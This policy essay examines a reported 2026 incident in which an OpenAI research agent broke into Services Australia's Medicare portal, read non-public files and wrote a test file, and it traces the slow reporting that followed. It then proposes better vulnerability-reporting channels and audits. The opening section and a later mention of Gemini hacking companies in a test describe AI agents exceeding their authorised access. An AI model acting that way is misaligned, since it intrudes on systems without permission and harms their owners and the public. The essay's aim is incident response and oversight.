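A genuine warning can be delayed even when nobody is spamming the channel. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed an Australian government agency to say that one of its models had got into a government server. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later, and OpenAI had already known for about a month.

### OpenAI's notice to Australia

In June, OpenAI told an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it read non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal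 records.

The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. The table combines the magazine's account of these messages with what Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

| Australian eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
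| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check and begin triage |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
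| About 18 September | Services Australia tells its minister |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator hear of it |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. According to Fischer and Presta, the company later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

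The government's nine-day delay had several causes. The email lay unread for almost 36 hours. Staff then took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the vulnerability, and the news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office. Spam could explain only the first delay. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that someone checked the inbox once a day and that sometimes many of the messages were hoaxes, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

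Her remark helps explain why the inbox got so little attention, but it isn't evidence that anyone took OpenAI's email for a hoax. Staff began triage during the same check in which they found the email. They later ran tests to confirm the vulnerability, which they would have had to do no matter who reported it.

OpenAI's choice of inbox also made the message look less important than it was. The email was about a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where strangers report possible weaknesses, but it described an intrusion that had already happened. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon conceded that telling government officials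 directly would have been more appropriate.

### What both sides changed

Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and send them regular updates. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and adding monitoring during training (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). It has named four agencies whose sites its models accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

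The Australian government ordered an urgent review of its own arrangements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers companies' reporting duties and how agencies escalate incidents and share information. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations. The recommendations include considering reporting deadlines for AI agents' cyber incidents but don't set any (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

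Immediate notices will create more work for the people who receive them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of agent runs, and a company that reports every odd access before investigating will send some false alarms. The extra work is reasonable if the notices are short and the recipient can tell at once who sent them.

### A faster route for developers

A *verified lane* is a separate route for senders whose identity the recipient has already checked. A developer and a government agency could set one up as follows:

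1. Each side names at least two contacts and gives a phone number that someone answers at any hour.
2. The developer registers a cryptographic key and uses it to sign its notices.
3. When a signed notice arrives, software checks the signature and alerts whoever is on duty.
4. If a message claims to come from the developer but has no valid signature, staff call the registered number to check.

The lane would take little effort to run, because few companies develop frontier models. If ten of them each sent five short notices a month, and each notice took ten minutes to read, staff would spend about eight hours a month reading them. A signature shows who sent a notice but not whether it is complete or correct, so staff would still have to investigate it.

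Developers can exchange contacts with one cyber agency in each country, since they can't do so with every organisation that their agents might break into. The agency would then find the right people. Australia's agency could have called Services Australia on 10 September, and the ministers' offices could have heard the same day.

The lane also needs a deadline by which a person must acknowledge each message, since an automatic reply proves only that the message arrived. With a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI would have known by 2.42am on 11 September that nobody had acknowledged its email, about 11 hours before staff found it. A four-hour deadline would be more useful for a confirmed intrusion. If nobody replies by the deadline, the developer should use a second route, such as calling the national agency or a coordinator like CERT.

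Some developers will still send urgent messages to the public inbox, and so will outsiders. Software can flag messages for prompt human review when they contain certain words, but an urgent message may not contain the obvious ones. The published passages of OpenAI's email, for example, don't contain "breach", "hack" or "unauthorised". They describe a model that made a server "carry out instructions" without a password. The list should therefore include the names of AI developers and phrases about files, passwords and servers. A language model could also flag messages that describe a completed intrusion in other words.

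If 20 of an inbox's 200 daily messages trigger an alert and each takes two minutes to read, the alerts add 40 minutes of work a day. Spammers will learn which words trigger an alert, so an alert should affect only how soon someone reads a message. Messages without those words should stay in the ordinary queue. Services Australia already had a round-the-clock security operations centre that could have received such alerts.

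The agency needed an internal rule to shorten the four days after staff confirmed the vulnerability, because faster reading would not have done so. For example, the rule could require staff to tell the minister and the national coordinator within 24 hours of confirming that an outside party has entered a government system.

Together, these measures might have saved about a week. OpenAI could have saved nearly a month by sending a one-page notice as soon as its security team recorded the breach. Even a 72-hour deadline like the one in New York's law, counted from 12 August, would have brought the notice forward by 26 days.

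### Auditing rejected reports

The Australian email was only late, but a genuine report that a filter discards may never reach anyone. The operator can estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of the rejected reports.

Suppose a channel has rejected 20,000 reports, and auditors read 300 of them without finding a genuine one. If a share *r* of all the rejected reports were genuine, the chance of such a clean sample would be

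(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰.

At *r* = 1%, this is about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the rejected reports are genuine. With 20,000 rejected reports, the channel may still have missed up to about 200 genuine ones. A larger sample lowers this limit but takes more work. The table assumes 45 minutes per report.

| Rejected reports sampled, none genuine | Highest plausible share genuine | Genuine reports possibly missed, of 20,000 | Auditors' time |
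|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 225 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 750 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 2,250 hours |

Whether 200 missed reports is a lot depends on how many genuine reports the channel accepted. If reviewers confirmed 1,000 in the same period, the filter could have lost about 17% of all genuine reports. If they confirmed only 100, it could have lost two-thirds. In either case, the operator could truthfully report that 99% of its rejections were correct.

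If the auditors find three genuine reports among the 300, the best estimate is again that 200 were missed. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, or roughly 70 to 580 reports. The operator should look at what the three have in common, since one faulty rule is easier to fix than general carelessness.

A simple random sample is a poor way to check rare, serious reports. If 1,000 of the 20,000 rejected reports alleged severe harm, a sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them. Even if the auditors found no genuine warnings among those 15, the full 1,000 could still contain up to about 180. If they instead sampled 150 reports from the severe group and 150 from the rest, and again found no genuine warnings, that upper limit would fall to about 20. The limit for the other 19,000 would rise from about 200 to 380, which is a worthwhile tradeoff if those reports concern minor errors.

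The sample should include every kind of report that nobody acted on: those that software filtered out, reviewers rejected, or the team had no time to read. The auditors should be people who did not make the original decisions. The operator can mix in some accepted reports and hide all the outcomes so that the auditors don't assume every report is worthless.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the genuine reports they read, they could find none in a sample of 300 even if there were about 250 missed reports.

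### Planting test reports

An operator can measure how often its filter rejects genuine reports by taking past reports of confirmed flaws, changing the details, and submitting them through the ordinary form. Some should be badly written, some translated, and some sent from new or anonymous accounts, because a filter is most likely to reject genuine reports like these.

If 45 of 50 test reports get through, the channel loses about 10% of genuine reports of this kind, with a plausible range of 4% to 21%. When few rejected reports are genuine, auditors might have to read thousands of them to reach a similar estimate. Test reports also measure delay. A harmless one sent to the Services Australia inbox in the early hours of a Thursday might have shown that nobody would open it until Friday afternoon.

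At 45 minutes each, 50 test reports take up to 38 hours that reviewers could have spent on real ones. The operator should tell staff that tests occur, but not when. Someone who knows which reports are tests has to withdraw them before engineers start on a repair. Outsiders shouldn't run such tests without permission, because an invented report is spam to a volunteer project like curl, whatever the sender's purpose.

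The main weakness of this method is that every test resembles a flaw someone has already recognised, so a channel could pass every test and still reject the first report of a new kind of failure.

### Appeals and later events

Some rejected reports turn out to be right when somebody else later reports the same flaw or it causes an incident. Whenever a reviewer confirms a new flaw, software can search the rejected and unread reports for earlier descriptions of it. Investigators should do the same after every serious incident. Each match shows which warning the channel missed, who or what rejected it, and how much time was lost.

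These matches give only a minimum count of missed warnings, because a missed flaw won't appear among them if nobody reports it again and it causes no visible harm. The search also depends on the operator keeping rejected reports, including those from anonymous senders.

Reporters can find other mistakes themselves if the operator tells them why it rejected a report and lets them appeal. A different reviewer should decide the appeal, because Zheng and colleagues found that reviewers often disagree about similar reports. At DEF CON, participants often improved their reports after a rejection, so some appeals will succeed because the evidence is better and not because the first decision was wrong. The operator should count these appeals separately from those that correct a wrong decision.

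Recovering genuine reports through appeals takes much less review time than finding them through random audits. Suppose 1% of 20,000 rejected reports are genuine, people appeal 1,000 of the rejections, and 100 appeals succeed. If each review takes 45 minutes, the appeals take 750 hours, or 7.5 hours per genuine report recovered, while a random audit would take 75 hours per genuine report. But the appeals would recover only half of the 200 genuine reports, and without an audit the operator wouldn't know about the other half.

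The people who appeal are also not typical of everyone whose report is rejected. A professional who expects a bounty will appeal, but a nurse who reported one dangerous answer probably won't. Anonymous reporters can appeal only if they have a mailbox where they can learn of the decision. Careless senders can use a language model to appeal every rejection. Limiting each report to one appeal, and asking the sender to identify a specific mistake or add evidence, would stop most of these careless appeals without charging a fee.

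### Figures to publish, and how to game them

Outsiders can judge a channel only if its operator publishes figures about it, but the operator can use each figure to look better than it is.

| Figure | How an operator could game it | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports received | Count duplicates to look overworked, or hide the form to look trouble-free | Totals before and after merging duplicates, for each route |
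| Confirmation rate | Narrow the scope, or leave out reports that software rejected | The scope, and the outcome of every report received |
| Median response time | Send automatic replies, or answer easy reports first | Time to a person's reply, including the slowest 10% |
| Age of the backlog | Close old reports without deciding them, or restart the clock after asking a question | Number closed without a decision, and age since first arrival |
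| Appeal results | Make appeals hard to file, or let the first reviewer decide them | Number of appeals, share that succeed, and who decides |
| Estimated false rejections | Sample only obvious spam, or use easy test reports | Sampling method, sample size and the range of the estimate |

The confirmation rate is particularly easy to misread because it depends on whether ordinary bugs count. At curl in 2026, the rate was 15% without them and 58% with them. A reader needs both figures to tell whether the maintainers were receiving worthless reports or accurate reports of minor faults.

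A median response time can hide many unanswered reports. If a team answers 60 of 100 reports within an hour and never answers the other 40, its median is still an hour or less. Response times also depend on when measurement starts. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to respond after OpenAI's email arrived, but its response would look immediate if measured from when staff opened the email.

If managers reward reviewers for closing reports quickly, reviewers will reject more of them, because rejecting a report can take five minutes and confirming one may take hours. An operator that publishes its response times should therefore publish its audit results alongside them. An outside body should choose the audit sample and hold the test reports, because the operator benefits from a low estimate of how many genuine reports it rejects.

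An attacker could use detailed, up-to-date backlog numbers to time a flood for when it would do the most damage, so publishing quarterly totals is safer. A channel that receives 20 reports a year has too few for a meaningful confirmation rate and should describe the outcomes instead.

### What happens when nobody answers

Reporters who hear nothing can't tell whether the recipient is working on a fix, has rejected the report or has never opened it. Some give up, and others publish the flaw, which may get a quick response from the developer but also informs attackers.

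In 2013, a researcher named Khalil Shreateh told Facebook about a flaw that let him post on strangers' pages. Facebook's security staff replied that it was not a bug. He then demonstrated it by posting on chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's page, and Facebook fixed the flaw. The company refused to pay him because he had used real people's accounts without permission, though its security chief conceded that staff had dismissed the report too hastily.

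Companies and governments also respond when they expect publicity. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. According to Information Age, the released messages show that staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready.

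A recipient can, with little effort, make people more willing to wait by using software that shows each reporter whether a person has opened the report, what that person decided, and when to expect the next update.

The recipient should also agree in advance when the reporter may publish. After a rejection, waiting 14 days would leave time for an appeal. If the reporter doesn't appeal, or loses, the recipient has little reason to demand further secrecy, because it has already decided that the report describes no flaw. Publication would then let others check that decision. It would also help attackers if the rejection was wrong, which gives the recipient a good reason to take the appeal seriously.
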